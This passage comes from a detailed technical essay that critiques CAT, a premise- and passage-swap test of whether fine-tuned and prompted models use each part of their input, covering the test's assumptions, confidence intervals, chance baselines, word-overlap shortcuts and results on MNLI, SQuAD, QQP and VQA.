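If a model labels an original pair neutral, the expected answer after the swap is still neutral. A model that uses the premise should therefore answer "neutral" both times. A model that doesn't use the premise would do the same, so counting changed answers can't distinguish the two models. Keeping these pairs would only lower the scores of models that use the premise. If a third of the pairs in a dataset were neutral, a perfect model would score 67%.

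The score describes only the items to which the model gives a non-default label. A model might ignore the premise mainly on pairs that it calls neutral, and Elazar and colleagues leave measuring those cases to future work. A model that always gives the default label has no score, because S is empty. This happened to the smallest T5 model on RTE when its prompt contained three tuples of demonstrations.

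It also means that two models are rarely tested on exactly the same items, since each model's own answers determine which items count. To see whether this matters, Elazar and colleagues rescored their fine-tuned NLI models using only items on which the models' original answers agreed. On MNLI, all twelve scores fell by between 3.5 and 5.1 points, but the only change in ranking was that two models with nearly equal scores traded places.

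They call the average difference minimal. That is fair for comparing models, but four points can matter to someone who wants to quote a single score. The score may have dropped because a dozen models tend to agree on the items with the most obvious clues, which are also the items a model can most easily answer without the premise.

On RTE, two models fell from above 99% to 93.3%. Since 14 out of 15 is 93.3%, the shared set may have been tiny.

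### Checking the label-flip assumption by hand

CAT assumes that the original answer is wrong for a randomly swapped pair. When this label-flip assumption fails, an attentive model rightly keeps its answer, but the test counts it as inattentive. If the assumption fails for 10% of swaps, a perfect model scores 90%.

Checking by hand whether swapping makes the original answers wrong takes an hour or two per dataset. Elazar and colleagues made 50 swapped pairs for each dataset and judged whether a representative model's original answer was wrong for each new pair. These judgments give the highest attentiveness a perfect model could reach. It also helps to record the correct label of each new pair, which gives the highest default-label rate a perfect model could reach.

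The 92% for VQA 2.0 is an average over question swaps and image swaps. All 25 question swaps made the old answer wrong, but 4 of the 25 image swaps did not. These four were mainly yes/no questions whose answer was "no" for both images. A perfect model would therefore score about 84% on image swaps, so BLIP's 65.1% is closer to the best possible score than it looks. With only 25 image swaps, though, the true share that leave the old answer correct could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

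Even if all 50 randomly chosen swaps pass, the assumption could still fail for about 6% of all swaps. If it fails for a fraction f, the chance of finding no failures among 50 is (1 − f)^50, which drops to 5% when f is 5.8%. When no pair fails, this upper limit on f is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 pairs. For SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA, where 49 of 50 pairs passed, the limit is about 9%.

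This is a worst case for any one dataset. MNLI, WANLI, RTE, QQP and PAWS together had no failures in 250 pairs, which puts their average failure rate below about 1.2%. Errors of that size matter little when one model scores 65% and another 80%, but they do affect whether a difference between 98% and 100% is meaningful.

### Why SNLI failed the check

Elazar and colleagues discarded SNLI because neutral was correct for only 70% of their 50 swapped pairs.

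In their example, the original premise describes a hiker in a red hat with a huge backpack. It entails the hypothesis that a person in a hat is walking over tough terrain with a big bag. The swap replaces the premise with one in which a man stands at a chalkboard and points at a drawing. Elazar and colleagues labeled the new pair a contradiction, though one might expect it to be neutral, since a man can stand at a chalkboard while someone else hikes elsewhere.

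They did so because SNLI's labels make sense only under the convention that a person in the premise and a person in the hypothesis are the same person whenever that is reasonably possible, and nobody can stand at a chalkboard while hiking. The captions reuse the same few words (man, woman, boy, people), so random pairs often seem to describe one person doing two incompatible things.

The hiker is an odd choice of example because the swap changed the correct label from entailment to contradiction. A model that followed the change would count as attentive under the formula above and would score worse only on the default-label rate. The 70% for SNLI is the percentage of pairs for which neutral was right, while the 92% to 100% for the other datasets is the percentage for which the old answer was wrong. These figures are not directly comparable, and SNLI would probably have scored above 70% on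 the second measure.

Dropping it was still sensible. Suppose the hypothesis is that a man is sleeping, and this contradicts the original premise. It will also contradict any other caption in which a man is doing something, so a model that uses the premise should answer "contradiction" both times, and CAT would score that as a failure. Hypotheses about sleeping are also among the best-known shortcuts in SNLI, so the test would give wrong results on some of the items where its result matters most.

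### A worked example

Take an invented NLI model and a development set of 1,000 pairs. The model labels 340 of them neutral, which leaves 660 to score. Five swaps for each make 3,300 new pairs, so the whole test takes 4,300 queries. The answers after the swaps come out as follows:

| Answer after the swap | Swaps | Percentage | Adds to attentiveness | Adds to default-label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
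| Same as before | 990 | 30% | no | no |
| Neutral | 1,650 | 50% | yes | yes |
| The other non-neutral label | 660 | 20% | yes | no |

The model changed its answer in 2,310 of the 3,300 swaps, so its attentiveness is 70%. Its default-label rate is 50%. The 20-point difference comes from swaps where the answer changed from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. In those cases the premise clearly affected the answer, but the model still labeled two unrelated sentences as related.

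If someone forgot to drop the 340 neutral items, and the model kept answering neutral on all 1,700 of their swaps, the score would be 2,310 out of 5,000, or 46%, even though the model's behavior was the same.

### How precise the score is

Elazar and colleagues report each score as a mean and a standard deviation over the five draws. For their fine-tuned models on MNLI, the standard deviations are between 0.1 and 0.6 points. They measure only how much the score depends on which replacement premises the program drew. All five draws use the same items, so the standard deviations leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items and are not the full margin of error.

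The invented model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose its answer changes after every swap on 462 of the 660 items and never changes on the other 198. Each draw then gives exactly 70%, and the standard deviation is zero. But a different random sample of 660 items would contain a different number whose answers never change. The standard error from sampling items is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 660), or 1.8 points, which makes the 95% interval roughly 66.5% to 73.5%.

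A bootstrap includes this uncertainty. It imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the items already at hand, and it needs no further queries:

1. For each scored item, compute c_i, the fraction of its five swaps that changed the answer.
2. Draw 660 items at random from the 660, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average their c_i values.
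4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and sort the averages. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of a 95% interval.

Resampling whole items keeps each item's five swaps together. Treating the 3,300 swaps as independent would give a standard error of 0.8 points, less than half the correct value in the example with the stubborn items.

The same reasoning helps with choosing k. Let p_i be the probability that a random swap changes the model's answer to item i. If B is the variance of p_i across items and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), then

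variance of the score = B / n + W / (n · k)

More swaps per item shrink only the second term. If B and W are both 0.105 in the invented example, the standard error is 1.8 points with one swap per item, 1.4 with five and 1.3 with twenty. Five is a reasonable choice, since twenty would reduce the error only slightly more. Testing more items is better if plenty are available. With one swap for each of 3,300 scored items, the standard error would be 0.8 points.

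In MNLI, the results for the three hypotheses that share a premise are probably somewhat alike, so it is safer to resample them together.

The bootstrap also fails when every swap changes the answer, because every resample then gives 100% and the interval has no width. Elazar and colleagues report several such scores on RTE, as 100.0 with a standard deviation of 0.0. The approximation from the hand check works here too. If all swaps of 100 scored items change the answer, up to about 3% of such items in general might still contain a swap that doesn't.

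A comparison of two models, or of one model with and without demonstrations, should use the same replacement premises in both runs. Each round of the bootstrap should resample from all 1,000 development items, drop the default-label answers separately for each run, and record the difference between the two scores. If the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero, the choice of items is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of demonstrations still might, and checking that requires rerunning the whole test with different ones.

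## What a score can hide

A program that ignores both sentences and guesses can score higher on CAT than a well-trained model. Elazar and colleagues report that BERT-large, fine-tuned on MNLI, labels 86.3% of the pairs correctly and has an attentiveness of 64.3%. A program that picks one of the three labels at random, with equal probability, would have an attentiveness of 66.7%.

### The score of a random guesser

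Suppose a program draws every answer without looking at the input. It gives label l with probability p_l and the default label d with probability p_d. CAT scores only the items whose first answer is not d, and among those the share with first answer l is p_l / (1 − p_d). The answer after the swap is a fresh draw, so it differs from l with probability 1 − p_l. Summing over the non-default labels gives

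chance attentiveness = 100 × Σ_{l ≠ d} [p_l / (1 − p_d)] × (1 − p_l) = 100 × [1 − Σ_{l ≠ d} p_l² / (1 − p_d)]

chance default-label rate = 100 × p_d

With three equally likely labels, the squared probabilities of the two labels other than d sum to 2/9, and 1 − p_d is 2/3. The program's answer therefore changes on 1 − (2/9)/(2/3), or two thirds, of the scored swaps. If the program outputs neutral 80% of the time and each other label 10%, its answer changes on 1 − 0.02/0.2, or 90%, of them.

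| Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction | Chance attentiveness | Chance default-label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 55% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 27.8% | 10% |

In a two-label task, both formulas reduce to p_d, so an even guesser scores 50%.

A model that answers from the hypothesis alone scores 0% on premise swaps, which is lower than a model that guesses. A score in the sixties can therefore come from quite different models. One model might switch to neutral on 60% of the items and never change on the rest. Another might guess evenly among the labels on 90% of the items and never change on the other 10%. Both have an attentiveness of 60%, but the first has a default-label rate of 60% and the second 30%.

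BERT-large's accuracy is too high for it to be guessing. A model using greedy decoding doesn't draw its answers at random either, but when it can't classify a pair reliably, its answer may depend on some irrelevant detail of the wording. A new premise changes those details too, and if the answer changes as a result, CAT counts this as attentiveness. Elazar and colleagues leave out the scores of models whose accuracy is not significantly better than random, which removes models that guess on every pair but not models that guess on some of them.

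The invented model from the worked example shows why the chance level is worth computing. It labelled 34% of the pairs neutral. If it split the rest evenly between entailment and contradiction, random guessing with the same label frequencies would score 67%, so the model's attentiveness of 70% would be only slightly above chance. Its default-label rate of 50% is better evidence that the swaps affected its predictions, since random guessing would give 34%.

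The chance level also changes with how often a model gives each label. If the two other labels are equally common, chance attentiveness is (1 + p_d)/2, so a prompt that lowers the share of neutral answers from 60% to 20% lowers chance attentiveness from 80% to 60%. This is one possible explanation for the GPT-3 result and a reason to publish the share of each label among the model's original answers.

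### Changes to the wrong label

A switch from entailment to contradiction raises the attentiveness score, but a shortcut may have produced the new answer. For example, a model may correctly label a pair as entailment because the two sentences match closely, even though the hypothesis contains the word "never". When the premise is swapped for an unrelated one about traffic, the model has only "never" to go on and answers "contradiction".

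The default-label rate leaves these changes out, but it doesn't say where the other answers went. A table of first answers against answers after the swap does. Here is one way the 3,300 swaps of the invented model could break down:

| First answer | Neutral after the swap | Entailment after the swap | Contradiction after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1,000 | 150 | 500 |
| Contradiction | 650 | 160 | 840 |

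The totals match the earlier example, with an attentiveness of 70% and a default-label rate of 50%. But the 70% doesn't show that the model changed 91% of its entailment answers and only 49% of its contradiction answers. The model apparently needs a fitting premise to predict "entailment", but often predicts "contradiction" from the wording of the hypothesis alone.

Some wrong changes are milder than others. Calling two unrelated sentences a contradiction is a milder error than calling them an entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral is blurry even for people who build datasets. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) merged those two labels into "non-entailment" for their NLI test set because the right choice was often unclear.

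### Models that only match words

HANS, a test set by McCoy and colleagues, tests for a shortcut that CAT can't detect. A model might label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

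Suppose a model predicts entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words, and neutral otherwise. Randomly paired premises and hypotheses share few words, so a swap would nearly always change the model's prediction from entailment to neutral. Its attentiveness and default-label rate would then both be close to 100%. The model counts as attentive under the definition used here because its answer depends on the premise, but it only checks the premise for shared words.

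Few training pairs in MNLI contradict the rule. McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and found 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 labeled something else. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly with a second crude rule about negation.

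HANS contains 1,000 sentence pairs generated from each of 30 templates. Some templates test word overlap in general. Others test two special cases, in which the hypothesis is either an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. For instance, the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "The artist slept" but doesn't entail it. Half the pairs are entailments, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

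McCoy and colleagues used HANS to test BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. The models were almost always right when the label was entailment, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it wasn't. BERT had 84% accuracy on MNLI, but 0% on HANS pairs that exchange subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%).

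These models are from 2019 or earlier, so the results show that a model can fail this way, not that any current model does. A good HANS score can also mislead, because a model trained on its templates may have learned little else. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. But when they left entailed passive sentences out of the added pairs, BERT scored 0% on those sentences.

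Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on word overlap could score almost perfectly on CAT. They trained their fine-tuned models for ten passes over the data because earlier work suggested that longer training reduces this reliance, but that precaution doesn't apply to prompted models. In PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), pairs share most of their words whether or not they are paraphrases, which makes them hard to tell apart. Random swaps remove that difficulty. GPT-3 without demonstrations changed its answer after 99.9% of PAWS swaps, but it labeled only 71.7% of the original pairs correctly, against a majority baseline of 55.8%.

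A researcher can check existing swaps for the problem by sorting them according to how many of the hypothesis's words appear in the new premise. If the model keeps its "entailment" answer more often as the overlap grows, it may be matching words. But the answer may also still be correct, since a premise that shares more words with the hypothesis is more likely to be related to it, so someone has to read a sample of the high-overlap pairs to check.

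### Models that read only the swapped part

The chance formula also gives the premise-swap score of a model that reads only the premise. The new premise is drawn at random, so the model's answer after the swap is unrelated to its first answer. Its attentiveness to the premise therefore equals that of a random guesser with the same label shares, which is 66.7% for three equally frequent labels.

Poor accuracy would reveal a premise-only model on MNLI, but it might not on WANLI, where the premises contain clues to the label. Elazar and colleagues swapped both parts only for the image datasets, so their WANLI scores, which range from 97.8% to 99.8% for the fine-tuned models, cover the premise alone. A premise-only model that predicted neutral half the time could score at most 75%. To reach 97.8%, it would have to predict neutral for about 96% of the pairs, which the models' accuracies of 69%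 to 77% rule out. These models therefore do use the hypothesis, but measuring how often their answers depend on it requires swapping the hypothesis.

### Items that drop out, and items that differ

The invented model's score of 70% excludes the 340 items it labels neutral. Its attentiveness over all 1,000 items could be anywhere from 46%, if it uses the premise on none of those 340, to 80%, if it uses the premise on all of them.

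One easy check, which Elazar and colleagues did not run, is to replace the premise of a neutral item with a copy of the hypothesis. Every sentence entails itself, so the answer should change to entailment. A model that still predicts "neutral" is not using the premise on that item. A changed answer is weaker evidence, because two identical sentences are an unusual input and a model that only matches words would also get it right. The same check works for paraphrase detection, but not for reading comprehension.

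The scored items also differ between models. When Elazar and colleagues rescored their fine-tuned models on shared items, BERT-base fell from 74.6% to 70.8% on MNLI, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores only changed from 34.9 to 35.0 points. On WANLI, no score changed by more than 0.6 points.

That is reassuring for fine-tuned models, which agree on most items anyway. Elazar and colleagues report no such check for prompted models, where it matters more because a new prompt can change many of the original answers. Suppose a model scores 70% on 660 items without demonstrations. With demonstrations, it stops calling 140 other items neutral, so they join the scored set, and it changes its answer on only 30% of their swaps. The overall score falls to 63% even though the model behaves as before on the 660 items. Rescoring both runs on the items they share would show this without running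 the model again. For comparing two runs, the items those two share are better than the items shared by a dozen models, because there are more of them and the score is therefore more precise.

### Random pairs as unusual inputs

Swapping parts between examples can create pairs that nobody would write, such as a premise about a barking dog with a hypothesis about shuffling men. Statisticians object in general to tests that create such combinations. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) argue that when two variables go together in the training data, shuffling one of them forces the model to extrapolate, or make predictions for combinations unlike any it has seen. For example, if a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

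An earlier version of the paper, *Please Stop Permuting Features* by Hooker and Mentch (2019), demonstrates the effect on artificial data. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise, so Hooker and Mentch knew how much each variable mattered. When the variables were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for random forests and small neural networks. After they gave two of the variables a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The ranking stayed correct for linear models, so the error requires both correlated variables and a flexible model.

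Crowd workers wrote each hypothesis in MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, for a specific premise, so even the neutral pairs share a topic. A model fine-tuned on MNLI has therefore seen very few pairs of unrelated sentences.

In the simulations, the error made variables look more important than they were. For CAT, it could raise or lower the score. A model may answer erratically on strange pairs, which raises its score. Or it may compare the two parts only when they are related and otherwise rely on clues in the hypothesis, which lowers it. In that case, a low score accurately reflects how the model handles swapped pairs but is misleading about how it handles ordinary ones. Much the same ambiguity led Elazar and colleagues to reject deleting the premise.

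A defender of CAT can reply that a real premise is at least more natural than a missing one. That seems right, but Hooker and colleagues object to the combination of the two halves, so their objection applies even when each half is natural on its own.

Their own paper contains a better reply. They distinguish their aim, learning about the world from a model, from a "model audit", which takes a model as fixed and summarizes its behavior. CAT is an audit. If a fine-tuned model calls the dog and the shuffling men an entailment, statistical bias doesn't change the fact that it did. Hooker and colleagues still say that, even for a fixed model, whether shuffling is appropriate depends on the application, and this seems to be the central issue. A system that checks claims against documents found by a search engine will often get a document unrelated to the claim, so random pairs resemble its normal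 input. But for a system that only compares two descriptions of the same event, a random-swap score measures behavior on inputs that will never occur.

### Harder swaps

Hooker and colleagues recommend either training a new model or drawing the replacement conditionally on the rest of the input, and ideally both. Training a new model is no use for auditing an existing one. Conditional replacement could work, and statisticians continue to refine it. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the objection, with retired children as an example of what shuffling can create. One of them, Cynthia Rudin, is also a co-author of the paper that introduced model reliance. In one of their methods, a program

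1. converts each variable to a standard normal scale,
2. predicts the variable of interest from all the others,
3. shuffles only the residuals, the part that the prediction missed, and adds them back,
4. converts the result to the original scale.

They prove that the new points have the same distribution as the old ones if a Gaussian copula (a standard model of how variables depend on each other) describes the data.

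Replacing a premise with another on the same topic follows the same idea as subtracting a prediction, which can't be done directly with sentences. It keeps the topic, which the hypothesis predicts, and varies the rest of the premise. For MNLI, the easiest version takes the replacement from the same genre. A stricter version takes the premise that shares the most words with the hypothesis, which also makes the test harder for a model that only matches words. For SQuAD, the replacement could be another passage from the same article.

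Conditional replacement changes what the score means. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that a variable's importance becomes proportional to the variance that remains once the other variables are known. For two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.9, that is 19% of the full variance, so the importance drops by about four fifths even though the model hasn't changed. Something similar should happen with text, because the closer the new premise is to the old one, the more often a good model will correctly give the same answer.

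Harder swaps therefore make the labels less certain. The best available hint of how much comes from SNLI, where neutral was the right label for 70% of the 50 swapped pairs checked. With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The figure for same-topic swaps in MNLI might be higher or lower, and it can't be assumed to match the 100% found for random swaps in the hand check.

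The average failure rate isn't enough to correct the score. If the old answer stays right after 20% of the swaps, a model that scores 80% could be perfect, or it could have kept its answer on the wrong 20% of the pairs. Someone has to label each new pair, and plain accuracy is then the natural measure. The labeled pairs amount to a contrast set made without writing new texts. At the pace of the earlier hand check, labeling 300 pairs would take six to twelve hours, and an accuracy of 75% on them would have a standard error of 2.5 points.

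Evaluators should probably run random swaps on every item and labeled same-topic swaps on a few hundred. If a model repeats its old answers on random pairs but handles same-topic pairs well, its low score is likely due to the oddness of the random pairs. If it also repeats its old answers on same-topic pairs where people agree that the label has changed, extrapolation to odd inputs is a weak explanation for the low score.

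### What to report with a score

- Accuracy on the original pairs, and the share of each label among the model's answers.
- Attentiveness to each part, next to the chance level for those label shares.
- The default-label rate, and the table of first answers against answers after the swap.
- The number of scored items and the size of the development set.
- In a comparison, both scores on the items that the two runs share.
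- Accuracy on a test where word overlap misleads, such as HANS for NLI.
- How the program chose the replacements, and for what percentage of hand-checked pairs the old answer was wrong.

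## Fine-tuned models: attentiveness compared with dataset correlations

If one part of the input predicts the label, a model trained on that dataset might learn to ignore the other part. To test this, Elazar and colleagues compared how far a partial-input baseline beats the majority baseline on each dataset with how attentive a full-input model is after fine-tuning on the same data.

They fine-tuned twelve text models, a base and a large version from each of six families: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, T5, T5-1.1 and Flan-T5. The last three share a design but differ in their earlier training. T5-1.1 had only general pretraining, T5 had also trained on a set of labeled tasks, and Flan-T5 had trained on 1,836 tasks with instructions. For the image datasets, they used two more models, BLIP and ViLT. They trained each model on one dataset at a time, for ten epochs (passes over the training data).

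The table covers six of the eight text datasets. All figures are percentages, except the advantage, which is in points.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Best partial-input accuracy | Advantage over majority | Attentiveness of full-input models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 55.8 | 58.6 | 2.8 | 78.7–100 |
| WANLI | 48.3 | 55.7 | 7.4 | 97.8–99.8 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 63.2 | 10.5 | 97.0–100 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 78.8 | 15.6 | 97.1–99.9 |
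| MNLI | 35.4 | 61.7 | 26.3 | 46.9–81.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 33.4 | 98.5 | 65.1 | 97.6–99.5 |

Elazar and colleagues plotted each model's attentiveness against the advantage. They concluded that weak correlations between one part of the input and the label are associated with high attentiveness. But strong correlations don't reliably predict low attentiveness, since models trained on MNLI are often inattentive while models trained on reading comprehension are not.

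### Weak correlations and high attentiveness

The best support for the first conclusion is the contrast between WANLI and MNLI. Both are three-label NLI datasets, and WANLI was built from MNLI examples, but its hypotheses are much less predictive of the label. Every model with a WANLI score changed its answer after at least 97.8% of swaps, whereas no model exceeded 81.8% on MNLI.

The datasets also differ in label balance. The most common label makes up 48.3% of WANLI and 35.4% of MNLI. If that label is neutral, training on WANLI could make a model more likely to predict "neutral" in uncertain cases, which would raise its score whether or not the hypotheses leak the labels.

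RTE is weaker support. BERT-base has an attentiveness of 99.8% on it but an accuracy of only 65.3%, so it can detect that two random sentences are unrelated without being very good at inference. The baseline is also somewhat doubtful. Elazar and colleagues trained it on the field called "sentence1", which is the premise in the usual release of RTE. CAT swaps the premise, so the baseline should measure how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label, and the 10.5 points may not measure that.

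PAWS has the weakest correlations of all the datasets, yet three of its ten scored models were less attentive than the rest: BERT-large (85.9%), RoBERTa-base (80.5%) and RoBERTa-large (78.7%). RoBERTa-large therefore answered "paraphrase" for about a fifth of the random pairs, though it labeled 95.7% of ordinary PAWS pairs correctly.

A clue in a single sentence is unlikely to explain this, because the best single-sentence model beats the majority baseline by only 2.8 points. A likelier cause is that PAWS pairs nearly always share most of their words, so a model trained on them learns to detect small differences in word order but isn't trained on sentences that have nothing in common. This can't fully explain the result, though, because both DeBERTa models were trained on the same pairs and scored above 99%. Another training run of RoBERTa might also give a different result, and the reported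 standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

### Larger models on MNLI

According to the tables, T5-1.1-base has the lowest attentiveness on MNLI, 46.9%, although the text attributes this figure to the large version. The base version is more plausible because it barely learned the task. Its accuracy is 60.9%, only 4.5 points above the same model trained on hypotheses alone. The other eleven models have accuracies between 83.5% and 91.3% and attentiveness between 64.3% and 81.8%.

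Among those eleven, the large model is more accurate and less attentive than the base model in all five families where both sizes learned the task. Elazar and colleagues don't comment on this pattern.

| Family | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, large | Attentiveness, base | Attentiveness, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 64.3 |
| RoBERTa | 86.8 | 90.1 | 73.4 | 69.8 |
| DeBERTa | 90.0 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 68.6 |
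| T5 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 81.3 | 71.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1 | 90.4 | 81.8 | 77.1 |

This is the same combination that made the GPT-3 result surprising, but here it appears without any demonstrations. Differences in which items are counted can't explain it, because the large models also score 4 to 11 points lower on the items that all the models share.

The model families whose hypothesis-only accuracy rises most from base to large are not the ones that lose the most attentiveness. BERT's hypothesis-only accuracy rises by 0.5 points while its attentiveness falls by 10.3. For Flan-T5, the figures are 3.9 and 4.7. This is evidence against the explanation that larger models are less attentive because they learn the clues in the hypotheses more thoroughly.

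Another possibility is that the smaller models are more erratic. A model that often changes its answer for no good reason gets a higher attentiveness score, as the random guesser did. The default-label rate would help test this explanation. If the large models answer "neutral" as often as the small ones and only switch less between entailment and contradiction, their lower attentiveness is not a concern.

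The MNLI figures also allow a check of the second conclusion within one dataset. Across the eleven models, the correlation between hypothesis-only accuracy and full-input attentiveness is about 0.02. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.6, but there is no sign that models with higher hypothesis-only accuracy are less attentive to the premise when they have it.

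### Why reading comprehension is a poor test

Elazar and colleagues base their second conclusion mainly on reading comprehension, where both key numbers are misleading. A question-only version of DeBERTa-large gets 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, so the answer seems predictable from the question alone, yet the full-input models are about 98% attentive to the passage.

The question-only baseline works differently from the hypothesis-only baseline, despite the similar name. A hypothesis-only model receives no premise. A reading-comprehension model has to pick its answer from a passage, so Elazar and colleagues gave it a random passage and inserted the correct answer at a random place. If the inserted phrase is "the Treaty of Utrecht" and the passage is about immune reactions, the model can find the answer by looking for the phrase that doesn't belong.

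They cite Kaushik and Lipton (2018), *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, as the source of this procedure, but the original version was harder. Kaushik and Lipton put the answers to all the relevant questions in random order and filled the gaps with random words, so the model had to work out which answer belonged to which question. Their question-only model, a neural network called QANet, reached an F1 score of 4.0% on the first version of SQuAD, compared with 79.1% on the full task. (F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.) Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed. The models of 2023 were much stronger, but the easier procedure probably explains much of the jump from 4% to 98.5%.

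DeBERTa-large scores 89.6% on SQuAD 2.0 with the proper passages and 98.5% with the question and a doctored passage. On NewsQA, it scores 66.0% with the proper passage and 96.8% without it. A model with less information should not do 31 points better on the same task, so the two versions can't be the same task. On MNLI, by contrast, the best hypothesis-only model scores almost 30 points below the best full-input model.

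Elazar and colleagues suggest instead that the models score highly because they use grammar and knowledge from pretraining to pick out the right phrase. That may well help with many questions, but it doesn't easily explain the scores on unanswerable ones. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added over 50,000 of these to SQuAD in *Know What You Don't Know*, all written by crowdworkers to look like answerable questions. If the baseline inserts nothing for an unanswerable question, the lack of an out-of-place phrase reveals the label.

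The majority baseline of 33.4% also looks too low. Eleven of the twelve passage-only models score 50.1% on SQuAD 2.0, and the twelfth scores 50.2%. They presumably reply "no answer" to nearly every example, which would put the majority baseline at about 50% and reduce the advantage from 65 points to 48.

The attentiveness scores have their own problem. As noted earlier, a model that copies its answer from the passage nearly always has to change it when the passage changes. Suppose the passage says that a river is 310 kilometers long and the model correctly answers "310 kilometers". After a swap, the passage describes immune reactions and the phrase "310 kilometers" is no longer there to copy. If r is the chance that the old answer also appears in a random new passage, then

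attentiveness ≥ 100 × (1 − r)

for every model that copies its answers, including one that picks a phrase at random. For names, dates and quantities, r is small. It isn't zero, partly because many SQuAD passages come from the same article. Scores of about 98% are therefore roughly what the format of the task guarantees.

This applies to BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which usually answer by marking the start and end of a phrase in the passage. T5 models normally generate their answers, so they could repeat an old answer from memory. The six T5 models score 99.1% to 99.5% on SQuAD 2.0, so they rarely do. This is evidence that their answers depend on the passage, though a T5 model that only copied something from the passage would score just as well.

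Counting only "no answer" as a success would fix the problem. If the published scores were calculated this way, 98% would be impressive, but for the reasons given earlier, they more likely include any change of answer.

Even then, a random passage would be an easy case. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) describes how workers created the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 by writing one to five questions for each paragraph that were on its topic and mentioned something in it, but that it did not answer. These questions were hard for the systems of the time. According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, a strong system with an F1 score of 86% on the first version of SQuAD scored only 66% on the new one. DeBERTa-large's ordinary score of 89.6% on SQuAD 2.0, which mixes these questions with answerable ones, is better evidence than its swap score of 98.0% that it uses the passage.

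A model that uses the passage may still not understand much of it. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested fine-tuned BERT models on passages with their sentences shuffled. The F1 score fell only from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD, but from 60.1 to 48.2 on NewsQA, which has longer passages. Finding the right sentence seems to be enough to answer many SQuAD questions.

### QQP as a better test

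QQP, a dataset of question pairs from Quora, is a fairer test of the second conclusion. Its partial-input baseline is given only one of the two questions, just as a hypothesis-only model is given only the hypothesis. The best such model beats the majority baseline by 15.6 points. Eleven of the twelve full-input models have an attentiveness of 99.9%, and the other, T5-1.1-base, has 97.1%.

In points, the advantage on QQP is well below the 26.3 on MNLI, so one could argue that QQP simply has a weaker shortcut. But always answering "not-paraphrase" is already right 63.2% of the time, which leaves less room for improvement. Dividing the advantage by that room gives

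QQP: 15.6 / (100 − 63.2) = 42%

MNLI: 26.3 / (100 − 35.4) = 41%

The best partial-input models thus remove about the same share of the majority baseline's errors on both datasets. By this measure, one question in QQP predicts the label about as well as the hypothesis does in MNLI, yet the full-input models are far more attentive on QQP.

However, the number of labels could explain the difference. In a two-label task, the original answer for every scored item is "paraphrase" or "entailment", and both require the two parts to resemble each other. Random pairs don't, so even a model that only matches words will change its answer. In MNLI, the original answer for many scored items is "contradiction", which a model can easily keep for unrelated sentences if the hypothesis contains "never" or "nobody". The shortcut in QQP might also mostly lead models to answer "not-paraphrase" when they see certain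 questions. CAT would miss this because it drops items whose original answer is the default label.

WANLI shows that three labels don't always lead to low scores, so the data must matter too. Still, the fairest comparison with QQP would use only the MNLI items that a model first labeled as entailment. If attentiveness on those items were also near 100%, QQP would no longer be a counterexample, and the inattention on MNLI would be confined to contradictions. Elazar and colleagues collected the answers needed to check this, but they don't report scores by first answer.

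The second conclusion is probably right, because a baseline describes the data and not the full-input model. But the evidence for it is weaker than the plot suggests. The reading-comprehension models supply the most striking points but should hardly count, and QQP is only one dataset.

### Image datasets

On VQA 2.0 and NLVR2, Elazar and colleagues swapped each part in turn:

| Model | VQA accuracy | VQA, image swapped | VQA, question swapped | NLVR2 accuracy | NLVR2, images swapped | NLVR2, statement swapped |
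|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 77.5 | 65.1 | 89.6 | 81.1 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| ViLT | 70.3 | 63.6 | 89.3 | 74.6 | 93.3 | 93.1 |

On VQA 2.0, both models are less attentive to the image than to the question (the paper's text has a slip on this point, as mentioned earlier). On NLVR2, they are about equally attentive to both parts.

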